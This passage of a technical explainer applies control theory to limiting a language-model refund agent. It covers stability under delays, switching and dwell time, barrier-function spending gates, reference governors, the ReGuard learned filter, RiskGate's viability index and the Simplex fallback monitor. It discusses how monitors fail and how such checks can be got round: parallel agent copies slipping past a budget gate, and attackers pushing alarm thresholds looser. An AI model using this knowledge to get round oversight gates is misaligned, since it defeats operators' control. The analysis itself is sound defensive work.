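Suppose the harm rate $h$ falls linearly with the conservatism setting $\lambda$, so that $h = h_0 - b\lambda$. At each step $t$, integral control with gain $\eta$ and target $\alpha$ adds $\eta\,(h_t - \alpha)$ to $\lambda$.

At some setting $\lambda^*$ the harm rate equals the target. Writing $e_t = \lambda_t - \lambda^*$ for the distance from it, we have $h_t - \alpha = -b\,e_t$, and therefore

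$$e_{t+1} = (1 - \eta b)\,e_t$$

The distance shrinks if $1-\eta b$ is between −1 and 1, which requires $\eta b$ to be between 0 and 2. The setting approaches $\lambda^*$ from one side when $\eta b$ is at most 1, and overshoots it by a smaller amount each time when $\eta b$ is between 1 and 2.

In the refund shop, $\lambda$ can stand for the number of euros cut from the limit. Each euro cut lowers the harm rate by 0.05 percentage points, and the gain is €10 per point, so $\eta b = 0.5$. This is why the limit's distance from €34 halved each day, as the limit went from €50 to €42, €38 and €36. With a gain of €30 per point, the limit would go from €50 to €26, €38 and €32. With a gain above €40 per point, each overshoot would be larger than the one before.

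Now suppose that the audit results arrive one day late. The controller responds to yesterday's distance instead of today's:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \eta b\,e_{t-1}$$

Trying $e_t = z^t$ gives $z^2 - z + \eta b = 0$. The distance shrinks to zero if both roots have size below 1. When $\eta b$ is above ¼, the roots are a complex pair whose product is $\eta b$, so each has size $\sqrt{\eta b}$, and the loop is stable only if $\eta b$ is below 1. When $\eta b$ is below ¼, both roots are real and lie between 0 and 1, so the limit doesn't overshoot. With the shop's gain of €10, the limit now goes to €42, €34, €30, €30 and €32 before it settles.

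For a delay of $d$ steps, the equation becomes $z^d(z-1) = -\eta b$. At the edge of stability, a root has size exactly 1, so $z = e^{i\theta}$ for some angle $\theta$. Comparing the angles of the two sides gives $\theta = \pi/(2d+1)$, and comparing their sizes gives the ceiling

$$\eta b < 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{4d+2}\right)$$

The table applies this to the shop. The last column gives the largest gain at which the limit doesn't overshoot.

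| Delay in days | Ceiling on $\eta b$ | Ceiling on the gain (€ per point) | Largest gain without overshoot (€ per point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 4.18 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 2.99 | 0.70 |

With a week's delay, the shop's gain of €10 is more than twice the stable maximum. The shop knows $b$ only roughly. A fraud ring might double it, which would halve every gain in the table, so the shop should choose the gain for the steepest response it considers plausible.

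### Swings that an average hides

If the shop kept its gain of €10 with a week's delay, the limit would reach zero on day 7. It would stay there for a few days because the auditors' reports would still cover days when the limit was high. By day 16 it would be back at €50, and on day 29 it would be at zero again. The swings would continue, each cycle lasting about 22 or 23 days.

The average harm rate over each cycle would be below 0.9%, within the 1% target, so the controller would appear to work in a report of monthly averages. But a customer with an honest €30 claim would be paid at once one week and have to wait for a clerk the next, and the clerks would alternate between idle days and days when they had to sign every refund. The agent would also spend about a third of the time at its full €50 limit, with a harm rate of 1.8%. To detect these swings, an operator has to plot the limit itself.

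### Lyapunov functions

The calculation above works only for a straight-line relation between the limit and the harm rate. For more complicated loops, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state of the system a number that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. If they find one, the system must end up at the resting point, so they don't need to work out its exact path to show that the loop is stable.

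For the refund loop, we can use the squared distance $V = e^2$. Each step multiplies it by $(1-\eta b)^2$, which is less than 1 whenever $\eta b$ is between 0 and 2, so $b$ need not be constant. Suppose the shop knows only that each euro cut from the limit lowers the harm rate by between 0.02 and 0.15 points, depending on the limit and the day. With a gain of €10 and no delay, $\eta b$ then lies between 0.2 and 1.5, and every step removes at least 36% of $V$. The limit converges even if the shop doesn't know the true curve, as long as the resting point does not move.

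In practice, something always disturbs the loop. Input-to-state stability, or ISS, is the version of stability that allows for this. A system has it if

$$\|x(t)\| \le \beta(\|x(0)\|,\,t) + \gamma\big(\sup\|d\|\big)$$

The first term depends on where the system started and fades to zero. The second depends on the largest disturbance $d$ so far and is small when that disturbance is small. So a limited disturbance can push the system only a limited distance from its resting point.

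If the auditors' reading is off by $d_t$ on day $t$, the refund loop becomes $e_{t+1} = (1-\eta b)\,e_t + \eta\,d_t$. When the error never exceeds $D$ and $\eta b$ is at most 1, adding up the effects gives

$$|e_t| \le (1-\eta b)^t\,|e_0| + \frac{D}{b}$$

In the long run, an auditing error of at most 0.2 percentage points can therefore shift the limit by at most 0.2/0.05 = €4 from its correct value. A smaller gain doesn't reduce this figure, because the worst case is an error that is always in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel, and a smaller gain does reduce their effect. With the gain of €10, chance variation in the daily count makes the limit vary by roughly €3.60 around its resting point.

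### Treating the language model's error as a disturbance

*Large Language Models in the Loop*, the September 2026 survey, applies the same idea to a language model that sets the parameters of a conventional controller. It splits the model's output into an ideal value and an error:

$$\theta = \theta^* + \delta, \qquad P(\|\delta\| > \varepsilon) \le \beta(\varepsilon)$$

Here $\beta(\varepsilon)$ is an upper bound on the probability that the error exceeds $\varepsilon$. If the controller's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its parameters, a bounded error in the model's output causes a bounded disturbance to the system. A conventional loop with ISS should then stay near its equilibrium, at a distance that depends on the size of the error and the time between model calls.

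Other faults of language models have counterparts in networked control theory. Slow inference acts as a delay, and a failed call acts as a lost message, after which the controller keeps its previous setting. But a hallucinated answer looks like a true one, so the survey treats hallucination as the disturbance $\delta$.

The survey presents this argument as a "design template, not a theorem", and says the missing piece is a usable bound on $\delta$, which nobody has yet. A language model can be confident when it is wrong, so its stated probabilities don't show how often it errs. The survey calls finding such a bound the most important open theoretical problem in the field, and reports almost no stability analyses of this kind for systems with a language model in the loop.

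Without a bound on the error, the ISS inequality still holds, but it no longer rules anything out. The refund shop has a trivial bound, because a harm rate can't exceed 100%, but dividing roughly 100 points by 0.05 gives €2,000, forty times the whole limit. A bound that holds only with high probability is also less likely to hold throughout a longer period. If the error has an independent 1% chance of exceeding its bound each day, it has about a 97% chance of doing so at least once in a year, and the bound doesn't limit how large the error is when that happens.

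A designer can instead bound the effect of an error. If the gate enforces a limit of €50 and a separate cap of €3,000 on the day's payouts, the agent can't exceed that cap, however badly the language model behaves. The designer needs no statistics about the model to set this bound, but the cap doesn't prove that the limit settles.

### Why switching can destabilise a system

A switched system follows different equations in different modes. Shorten and colleagues give the example of a car with a manual gearbox. An agent that moves between levels of authority is also a switched system. Switching between modes can make the system unstable even if each mode is stable on its own.

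Suppose the refund shop tracks two backlogs, disputed refunds and waiting customers. Half of each backlog clears every day at both the upper and lower levels of authority. But at the upper level, the agent works through the queue hastily, and every waiting customer leads to two new disputes. At the lower level, the clerks spend so long on disputes that each dispute leaves two more customers waiting.

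If the shop starts with ten waiting customers and stays at the upper level, disputes rise to 20 and then fall, with fewer than one left after ten days. The same happens at the lower level with disputes and waiting customers swapped. But if the shop changes level every day, it has 45 disputes and about 191 waiting customers after four days, and both numbers keep growing. Each level temporarily enlarges one backlog, and the shop switches while that backlog is still large, so the other level multiplies it. The backlogs still grow slowly if the shop changes level every four days, but they die out if it changes every five.

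A long enough dwell time prevents such growth. In 1999, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that only the average has to be long enough. Their condition limits the number of switches $N$ in any period of length $T$:

$$N \le N_0 + \frac{T}{\tau_D}$$

where $\tau_D$ is the average dwell time and $N_0$, the chatter bound, allows for occasional bursts.

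The proof idea uses one Lyapunov function per mode. Within a mode, its function falls at some rate $r$. At a switch, the relevant function changes, and the new one may be up to $\mu$ times as large as the old. After time $T$ and $N$ switches,

$$V(T) \le \mu^{N}\,e^{-rT}\,V(0)$$

so $V$ dies away if the decline between switches outweighs the jumps. Hespanha and Morse prove that a long enough average dwell time always exists for stable linear modes (with a uniform margin of stability). They don't print a formula for it, but their conditions imply that

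$$\tau_D > \frac{\ln\mu}{r}$$

is enough. If a switch can multiply $V$ by 4 and $V$ otherwise falls at a rate of 0.2 per day, the average dwell time must exceed 1.386/0.2, or about 6.9 days. With an average of seven days and $N_0 = 3$, the shop could change level up to 13 times in 70 days, even if several of the changes came close together.

The average dwell time matters because hysteresis often can't guarantee a fixed minimum gap between switches. Hespanha and Morse studied a supervisor that picks one of $m$ controllers according to their recent errors, and switches only when the current controller's error score is at least $1+h$ times the lowest score. They showed that this supervisor has an average dwell time of $\ln(1+h)/(2\lambda m)$, where $\lambda$ here is the rate at which old errors fade. With two controllers, $h = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.01$ per day, this is about ten days. Earlier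 analyses had relied on the switching eventually stopping, which noise usually prevents.

A dwell time, or gap between switches, that guarantees stability as a minimum may not do so as an average, however. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives an example. A shop that has tested only switches at least seven days apart therefore can't conclude that an average of seven days is safe. *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* (Vu and Morgansen) shows that linear systems in which both the measurements and the switching signal arrive late are stable if the delays stay below certain limits and the average dwell time is long enough.

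### A stability budget for agents

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* brings these effects together for AI agents that operate a controller. Its five levels describe what the agent may change while it runs, whereas Feng and colleagues' levels describe the user's role.

| Level | What the agent may change at runtime | What this adds to the stability problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond what the designer's fixed rules prescribe | Only switching that the designer has planned |
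| 2 | Parameters within a fixed structure | Equations that vary over time |
| 3 | Which prepared controller, goal or tool to use | Switching that the agent itself decides on, and delays |
| 4 | How the parts of the controller fit together | New internal states that appear and disappear |
| 5 | New goals and designs, within set constraints | A policy that changes with every new goal |

The main theorem adds up everything that works against stability. Slightly regrouped, its condition is

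$$\gamma > A + G + \beta\bar\tau + \frac{\ln\nu_s}{\tau_s} + \frac{\ln\nu_c}{\tau_c}$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate at which the system settles when nothing else changes. $A$ and $G$ are the penalties for adapting parameters and for changing goals or designs, and each grows with the speed of the changes. The total delay is $\bar\tau$, and $\beta$ is the system's sensitivity to it. The last two terms are the average dwell-time condition again, once for switching controllers and once for rearranging them.

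In an invented example, $\gamma$ is 0.30 per day and the penalties are 0.05 for adaptation, 0.02 for the goal and 0.08 for delay, which leaves 0.15 for switching. If each switch can double the Lyapunov function and the agent never rearranges its controller, the switches must be more than 0.693/0.15 = 4.6 days apart on average. If the delay doubles, only 0.07 is left, and the average must exceed 9.9 days.

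The paper calls this a shared stability budget. Different teams or agents may control different terms, and none of them can check the condition alone. A supplier that makes its model slower could destabilise a loop even if the loop's owner changed nothing. An agent that always picks the option that currently looks best can also exceed the budget, because that rule doesn't limit how often it switches.

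The paper proposes enforcing a dwell time by using hysteresis on a score whose rate of change is limited. If the two thresholds are $2h$ apart and the score moves by at most $M$ per day, at least $2h/M$ days pass between switches. With the shop's thresholds of 0.5% and 1.5% and a harm rate that moves by at most 0.2 percentage points a day, the minimum is five days.

The result assumes that the score doesn't jump at a switch, but the shop's harm rate jumps when the clerk takes over. A running average that gives each new day a weight of 10% would remove the jump. For the agent with a harm rate of 2% alone and 0.4% under the clerk, the average would take about 23 days to fall from 1.5% to 0.5% and about 11 days to climb back. The dwell time would be ample, but the agent would still keep changing levels indefinitely, every few weeks instead of every day.

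### The framework's examples

All the examples in the paper are small simulated systems without a language model. One is a weight on a spring whose controller adapts its own gain. The weight comes to rest when adaptation is slow, but not when it is 20 times as fast. Speed only partly explains this, because the adaptation rule can only lower the gain. Once the gain drops below −1, the controller's force exceeds the spring's and pushes the weight away from its resting point, so the system would be unstable even if the gain stopped changing.

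The goal-switching example isolates the effect better. A controller alternates between two objectives. Under either one alone, the system's deviation shrinks in the long run by 6% or 7% per step. The deviation grows by about 2% every two steps when the objective changes at every step, but shrinks again when each objective stays in place for eight steps.

In another example, an agent switches between direct feedback and a longer pipeline with an estimator and an extra tool. The system's state grows much more when each pipeline stays active for eight steps than when they alternate at every step, because the longer pipeline has internal dynamics that take time to build up. A minimum dwell time helps only if every mode settles when left alone. The shop should therefore check that a week at each level does no damage before it requires its agent to stay that long.

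### Applying the conditions to limits set from outside

In the framework, the agent decides when to change the controller, whereas in the refund shop a separate autonomy controller changes the agent's limits. The dwell-time argument applies to both because it doesn't depend on who makes the change. For agents that nobody can analyse, the paper also proposes an arrangement much closer to the shop's, in which the language model only suggests changes and a fixed supervisory program rejects any that come too soon or go too far.

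Such a program can enforce the terms for adaptation speed and switching frequency on the right-hand side of the budget. It can't enforce $\gamma$, which depends on how the agent, the clerks and the customers respond. The theorem requires a Lyapunov function with a known rate of decline for every mode. An engineer can derive one for a robot arm from the equations of motion, but no such equations exist for an agent that reads customers' messages, and the paper acknowledges that its constants may be hard to verify for language models.

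The shop could estimate $\gamma$ by lowering the limit and measuring how quickly the harm rate settles. If the harm rate covers half the distance to its new level in three days, $\gamma$ is about 0.23 per day. But this estimate comes from one change under one set of conditions, and a model update could suddenly alter $\gamma$. With such an estimate, the budget is useful for choosing cautious settings but doesn't prove that the loop is stable.

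### Keeping the outer loop slower than the inner one

In the survey's preferred design, the conventional controller runs in milliseconds, and the language model adjusts it only every few seconds or minutes. An autonomy controller needs the same separation in timescale, so it should wait until the agent and the people around it have responded to one change before making another.

The cost of ignoring this is easy to calculate. Suppose that after each change of limit, the harm rate covers only a fifth of the remaining distance to its new level per day, because customers and clerks take time to adjust. In general, if it covers a fraction $c$ per day, the loop avoids overshoot only when

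$$\eta b \le \frac{c}{4}$$

so an inner loop that responds half as fast requires half the gain. With $c = 0.2$, the largest such gain is €1 per percentage point. At €10, the loop would still settle, but the limit would swing with a period of about 20 days and take about two weeks to halve the size of its swings.

When the audit results take a week, the shop can slow the controller down in two ways. It could keep its gain of €10 and change the limit only every eighth day, after it has seen a full day's results at the current limit. The distance to the resting point would then halve every eight days. It could also adjust the limit daily with a gain just under €1. The limit would then cover about 40% of the distance in eight days, which is a similar speed, and the smaller steps would make it far less sensitive to chance. The eight-day schedule is easier for a person to review, since they can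 see the results of each change before making the next one.

A slow controller gives a fraud ring more time, so the shop still needs a quick response. The shop can cut the limit immediately after a serious incident without starting a rapid cycle if it then loosens the limit slowly. TRAP, for example, can demote an agent in a single interval but needs three more for each promotion, so in the long run it averages at most one level change every two intervals. Whether that is slow enough depends on how fast the system settles.

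## Keeping the system inside a region computed to be safe

A stable loop can still settle in a state the shop wants to rule out, such as the €34 limit that cost more than the bank's €300 a day. To prevent this, control engineers define the acceptable states and check each action or command before it takes effect.

The safe region is the set of states in which the system violates no safety constraint. A system inside this region may still be unable to avoid a later violation. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car on a race track, heading for the edge so fast that it will leave the track whatever the driver does. A faster car needs more room to stay on the track.

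Slow payments can put the refund shop in the same position. Suppose it allows €10,000 a week in refunds that no clerk has signed. If €9,800 has left its account and the bank is still processing another €500, the shop is within its budget but can't stay there.

Engineers therefore look for a control invariant set of states, meaning that from every state in the set, at least one available action keeps the system in the set. If a controller always picks such an action, a system that starts in the set never leaves it, and the set is called forward invariant under that controller.

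### The barrier condition

A barrier function $h$ gives every state a safety margin, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. In its simplest form for systems that move in steps, the barrier condition is

$$h(x_{k+1}) - h(x_k) \ge -\alpha\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$. The margin may grow by any amount, but it may shrink by at most the fraction $\alpha$ per step. Applying the condition repeatedly gives $h(x_k) \ge (1-\alpha)^k h(x_0)$, so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative.

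Suppose the shop opens a desk for business customers, whose refunds can reach hundreds of euros, and applies the weekly budget of €10,000 there. The margin is what remains of the budget, and the gate deducts each payment on approval. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and €10,000 left, the gate caps the next unsigned refund at €1,000. If the agent refunds the full amount each time, the next two caps are €900 and €810.

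A plain budget corresponds to $\alpha = 1$ and would let the agent pay out the whole €10,000 in one refund. With $\alpha = 0.1$, five refunds can total at most €4,095, so a person who notices a problem after the fifth can still save 59% of the budget. The cap hardly affects small refunds, since the agent could pay 324 refunds of €30 before the cap fell below that amount.

Each step here is one refund, not a period of time, so a fast agent could make its five largest refunds within a minute. To limit the loss per day, the shop can make each step a day. The agent could then pay out up to €1,000 in total on Monday and, if it used all of that, up to €900 on Tuesday.

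### Why the agent's behaviour doesn't matter

To apply the condition when the margin is $h$ and the agent proposes a refund of $a$, the gate calculates the new margin, $h - a$, and approves the refund if $a \le \alpha h$. This check doesn't depend on why the agent proposed the refund or what the agent will do next, so the budget, like the cap on daily payouts, holds however badly the language model behaves. Splitting a refund into instalments doesn't get around the budget either, because the instalments use up as much of the margin as a single payment.

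The guarantee holds only if every payment passes through the gate and the gate updates the margin before it considers the next request. Suppose 11 copies of the agent each ask for €1,000 at the same moment, and the gate compares every request with the same €10,000. It will approve all 11, and the payments will exceed the budget by €1,000.

The guarantee also covers only what the gate can count. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, promises compensation that the shop never agreed to, or rejects an honest claim, the margin doesn't change. The gate can't distinguish wrong refunds from correct ones, so the budget limits the loss from wrong refunds only by counting every refund in full. Counting works less well for messages, since a cap on their number would stop useful ones and could still let a leak through.

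### What a barrier function needs from a model

For harms like these, the gate would have to predict how each action will change the margin, which requires a model of the system. In Wang and colleagues' definition, the next state is a known function of the current state and the action. Every state in the set must also have at least one action that satisfies the condition. The gate can always block a refund, which leaves the margin unchanged, but a car at high speed has no equivalent action.

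No general method exists for finding a barrier function. Engineers have methods for certain kinds of equations, but the functions they find often certify a smaller set than necessary. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the largest possible set. For each starting state, it computes the smallest safety margin the system will ever reach if it is controlled as safely as possible. The classical numerical version is practical only when a few variables describe the state, whereas the state of a language-model agent includes all the text in its context.

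Errors in the model enlarge the set that a designer can guarantee the system will stay inside. Suppose the shop wants no more than 100 customers waiting for a clerk, and defines the margin as 100 minus the length of the queue. Its model predicts how the refund limit will affect the queue, with an error of up to five customers a day, and these errors can accumulate. Under a theorem in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025), the margin could fall to −5/α. When $\alpha = 0.1$, that is −50, or 150 customers waiting. To be sure of staying at or below 100, the shop would have to plan for a maximum of 50.

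*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) points out that if every step carries the same small risk of leaving the safe set, no guarantee of staying inside it can hold forever. Engineers therefore limit the probability of leaving the set within a fixed period.

*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applies the fixed fraction to that probability. Suppose a car has a 99% chance of staying safe over the period, and the chance must not fall below 95%. With a fraction of 0.1, the next action may lower the expected chance by at most a tenth of the 4-point margin, to 98.6%. In the paper's simulations of a car on slippery roads, a language model turned the driver's instructions into a description of the safe region. But the probabilities came from a model of the car, and nobody has a comparable model of a refund agent and its customers.

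### A learned safety filter

Without such equations, a designer can train a model to estimate the margin. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) does this with ReGuard, a filter for language-model agents. ReGuard estimates how small the margin will get if the agent takes the proposed action and ReGuard then does its best to prevent a failure. If the estimate is zero or less, ReGuard replaces the action with one of its own. The method adapts Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, replacing the equations with a small language model that reads a text description of the situation.

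The researchers trained ReGuard in simulators using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In the main test, the model steered a simulated car around obstacles by answering multiple-choice questions.

| Who steered | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that could read the simulator's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| A model trained on a judge model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |

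The judge-trained model was the best of the alternatives that had no access to the true state. ReGuard steered well but was less reliable as a gate. It overestimated its ability to recover, so it detected only 56% of the actions after which it would have failed to keep the car safe. This error is serious in a gate, which then lets the dangerous action through.

The researchers also tested a monitor that checked only whether the next action would cause a failure. Combining this monitor with a separate recovery policy hardly improved success, even when the policy steered well on its own. The monitor often raised the alarm only when the car could no longer avoid the obstacle.

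In a test closer to the refund shop, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small model ReGuard was based on succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to support strong conclusions, and a gate that adds up the prices could enforce this budget without a learned filter.

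ReGuard's estimates come from training, so the proofs about exact safe sets don't carry over to it. It also needs a simulator that reports the real consequences of actions, and it has to be trained for one fixed definition of safety. For refunds, the shop would need simulated customers whose fraud resembles the real thing. (A designer who lacks a simulator may still have logs, which support other kinds of guarantee.)

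### Reference governors

An autonomy controller chooses a limit, not individual actions. The closest classical method for checking its choices is the reference governor, an add-on that adjusts the command to an existing control loop when the command would lead to a violation. If $r_k$ is the command that the controller requests and $v_k$ the one that the governor applies, then

$$v_k = v_{k-1} + \kappa\,(r_k - v_{k-1}), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1$$

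The governor picks the largest $\kappa$ for which its model predicts no violation if the command stays at $v_k$ from then on. When $\kappa = 1$, the new command equals the requested one, and when $\kappa = 0$, the command doesn't change.

A governor could solve the shop's problem with the bank. Under the shop's straight-line model, a limit of $L$ euros leads to $0.5L - 7$ wrong refunds a day, and the fraudsters claim the full $L$ each time. Suppose the limit is €20 and the controller requests €34. The predicted loss at €34 is €340 a day, so the governor uses a $\kappa$ of about 0.89 and raises the limit only to €32.47, where the predicted loss is €300. If losses peaked before settling, the governor would also have to keep the peak under €300.

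At that limit the harm rate is about 0.92%, slightly below the 1% target, so the controller keeps raising the limit it requests. The shop should calculate each new request from the limit the governor applied. Otherwise the requests will wind up, as the conformal setting did during quiet periods.

When the model is fixed, keeping the old command is a reliable fallback. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) uses this fact to prove that a system that starts with an admissible command always satisfies its constraints. Under further assumptions, the governor also reaches a constant requested command in finite time. Reference governors are closely related to barrier functions. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) links the barrier condition to the margin that determines how far a governor may move the command.

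The fallback can fail when the model changes. Suppose a fraud ring doubles the number of wrong refunds at every limit. The shop would lose €600 a day at €32.47, and it would have to lower the limit to €25.68 to bring the loss back to €300. But if the controller still requests €34, the classical governor can only set a limit between €32.47 and €34.

In *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, Oveissi and Goel (2026) studied this problem in systems that learn their model while they run. Their governor searches a range of commands, and if none satisfies the constraints, it picks one that keeps the predicted violation small. They tested it in three simulations and don't claim that it guarantees the constraints will be met. The refund shop is in a similar position because it would have to keep re-estimating its model as customers and fraudsters change.

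### Viability theory and RiskGate

Viability theory, developed by the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, describes the conditions under which a system can stay within its constraints forever. The viability kernel is the set of starting states from which at least one trajectory does so. For a controlled system, this is the largest control-invariant part of the safe region. A regulation map gives, for each state in the kernel, the controls that keep the system in the kernel.

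*Governing What You Cannot Observe*, from April 2026, applies these ideas to AI agents. Its system, RiskGate, allows an action $x$ only if

$$S(x) \ge U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + \varepsilon$$

$S$ estimates how well the action fits the agent's normal behaviour, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. The other three terms estimate risks that don't show up in a single action. $U$ measures drift with the KL divergence, $SB$ compares how often the system blocks different groups of customers, and $RG$ covers harmful sequences, such as a large transfer split into small ones. The paper presents the inequality as a design principle and notes that other risks may need more terms.

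RiskGate also predicts when the agent will reach the edge of its safe region. It tracks a margin for drift, one for fairness between groups, and one for the stability of its own learning. Each margin is at most 1 and becomes negative after a violation. Their weighted average, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, is the viability index $VI$. RiskGate fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index and, if the slope $b$ is negative, predicts that the index will reach zero after

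$$t^* = -\frac{VI}{b}$$

In the paper's example, a credit agent gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group. After 300 applications, the margins are 0.960 for drift, 0.376 for fairness and 0.833 for stability, which gives an index of 0.76. The index falls by 0.000624 per application, so the predicted time until it reaches zero, $t^*$, is about 1,219 applications. The fairness margin will reach zero after 181, but the other two margins keep the average high. The paper calls $t^*$ conservative, but here it overestimates the time left to respond. A separate limit on the difference between groups triggers the response. The paper suggests predicting a time for each margin, which would fix the overestimate.

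The index also misses harmful sequences. In the banking example with five transfers of $4,800, it stays at about 0.91 throughout, and a separate check on the sequence blocks the last transfer.

### What the Autopilot's theorem proves

RiskGate's slow loop, the Autopilot, adjusts four alarm thresholds: two for drift, one for differences between groups, and one for an emergency switch. It responds when the index falls below 0.3, when $t^*$ becomes too short, or when any margin reaches zero. If $u$ stands for the current thresholds, its regulation map is

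$$R = \{u' : u' \le u\} \cup \{\text{STOP}\}$$

The Autopilot can therefore lower the thresholds, leave them unchanged, or stop the agent. It stops the agent at the edge of the safe region if it can't lower the relevant threshold any further.

The paper proves that the viability kernel under these rules is never empty. The proof is short because the paper counts a stopped agent as viable. The Autopilot can leave the thresholds alone until the agent reaches the edge of the region and then stop it, so an admissible control always exists. The paper calls the theorem "deliberately weak", and it would hold even for an agent that had to stop after its first action.

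A proof that the agent can keep working safely would have to show that tighter thresholds reduce risk faster than drift increases it. The paper states a condition of this kind but doesn't test it. Stopping also has to be safe, but under the theorem even an agent that stops halfway through a refund counts as viable.

There is no quantitative evaluation of RiskGate yet. The researchers report no detection rates, false-alarm rates or comparisons with other systems, and the numbers in their examples follow from parameters they assumed.

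### The cost of only tightening

If a limit can only go down, every false alarm lowers it permanently. Suppose the shop tests for drift once a day, the test gives a false alarm on 5% of days, and each alarm cuts the refund limit by 10%. A year without any real drift brings about 18 false alarms, which leaves

$$0.9^{\,0.05 \times 365} \approx 0.15$$

or 15% of the limit. It falls from €50 to about €7.30, and loses half its value in the first 130 days or so. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the default for RiskGate's drift test, about 68% would remain.

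A person can put the limit back up after each false alarm. One agent would need a review every three weeks, but a company with 50 such agents would have to review more than 900 false alarms a year.

In RiskGate, one cut to the alarm threshold can also lead to another. The drift margin is $(\tau - D)/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold and $D$ the measured divergence. With a threshold of 0.085 bits and a steady divergence of 0.05, the margin is 41%. Five cuts of 10% bring the threshold to 0.0502 and the margin to almost zero, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The falling margin lowers the index and shortens $t^*$, both of which can trigger further cuts. The paper acknowledges that $t^*$ can't distinguish this effect from real drift, but accepts the error because it makes the system more cautious.

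The researchers' main reason for the rule is that an attacker could induce the system to loosen its thresholds. This would be dangerous because a looser threshold increases the margin, making the system appear healthy when nothing about the agent has improved. For example, if the divergence is 0.08 and the threshold is 0.085, the margin is only 6%, but doubling the threshold raises it to 53%.

This argument is strong for alarm thresholds, because loosening one changes the reading that is supposed to reveal the problem. It applies less directly to the refund limit, because an auditor would judge a €45 refund the same way whether the limit was €40 or €50. A patient attacker could still behave well until the limit rose, but the shop can restrict how much the attacker would gain by this.

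RiskGate itself allows its drift thresholds to rise. A separate learning component chooses them from seven or eight options based on past results, and it may choose a looser one. The paper's justification is that the component learns slowly and from evidence. However, the scoring penalises a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed anomaly. This favours looser thresholds, although the paper describes the scoring as conservative. An attacker who could influence the recorded results might also influence the choice of threshold.

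For refunds, the shop could raise the limit by 1% after every day without an alarm, up to a maximum of €50. The same false alarms would then leave the limit at about €47 on average, instead of €7.30 after a year. An attacker whose fraud had brought the limit down to €25 would need at least 70 days without an alarm to restore it to €50, and only a person could raise it further.

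## Certifying a limit from logs when the agent is a black box

Barrier functions need a model of the system, which nobody has for a language-model agent. Engineers faced a similar problem earlier with control software that was too complex to verify, and they developed the Simplex architecture to handle it. An unverified controller runs the system until a monitor finds that the controller's next command could lead to an unsafe state. The monitor then switches to a simpler, verified fallback, so the safety argument doesn't depend on the unverified controller.

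### The Simplex architecture

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented Simplex as a way to upgrade industrial and military software without shutting it down. The standard practice was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. This made upgrades awkward because a new version had no effect until most of the computers ran it, and by then a fault in it would make the whole system fail. In a demonstration of Simplex, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while members of the audience put bugs into its control software. Sha and colleagues report that the audience's changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

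*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified program stops it from adding, deleting or changing items and checks that its output is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The output is correct no matter what does the fast sorting, even if it is a person.

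A monitor may be able to predict whether the fallback could still recover after a command to a physical system, even though it often can't tell whether the command is the right one. Under Sha's rule, the monitor rejects only commands that might make recovery impossible. The Boeing 777's main flight controller, for example, should keep the aircraft in states that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle.

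The fallback therefore determines how much freedom the unverified controller gets. If engineers underestimate the region from which the fallback can recover, the monitor switches to it too early (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*). The system also needs a rule for handing control back. An earlier design for a delivery robot returns control only after a minimum dwell time, and only if the predicted next state is safe (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*). *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that runtime checks can replace advance verification of the fallback.

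Some designers already use the pattern with AI agents. *GURU* (2026), for example, places a rules engine between learned agents and validated solvers. In the refund shop, the fallback is the clerk, who can take over any case before the shop pays the refund. The monitor is harder to build because it has to recognise actions that could lead to harm several steps later.

### Turning transcripts into states

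*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) builds such a monitor from an agent's ordinary logs. The monitor bounds the chance that the agent causes irreversible harm before its task ends, and the bound holds for any agent behind it.

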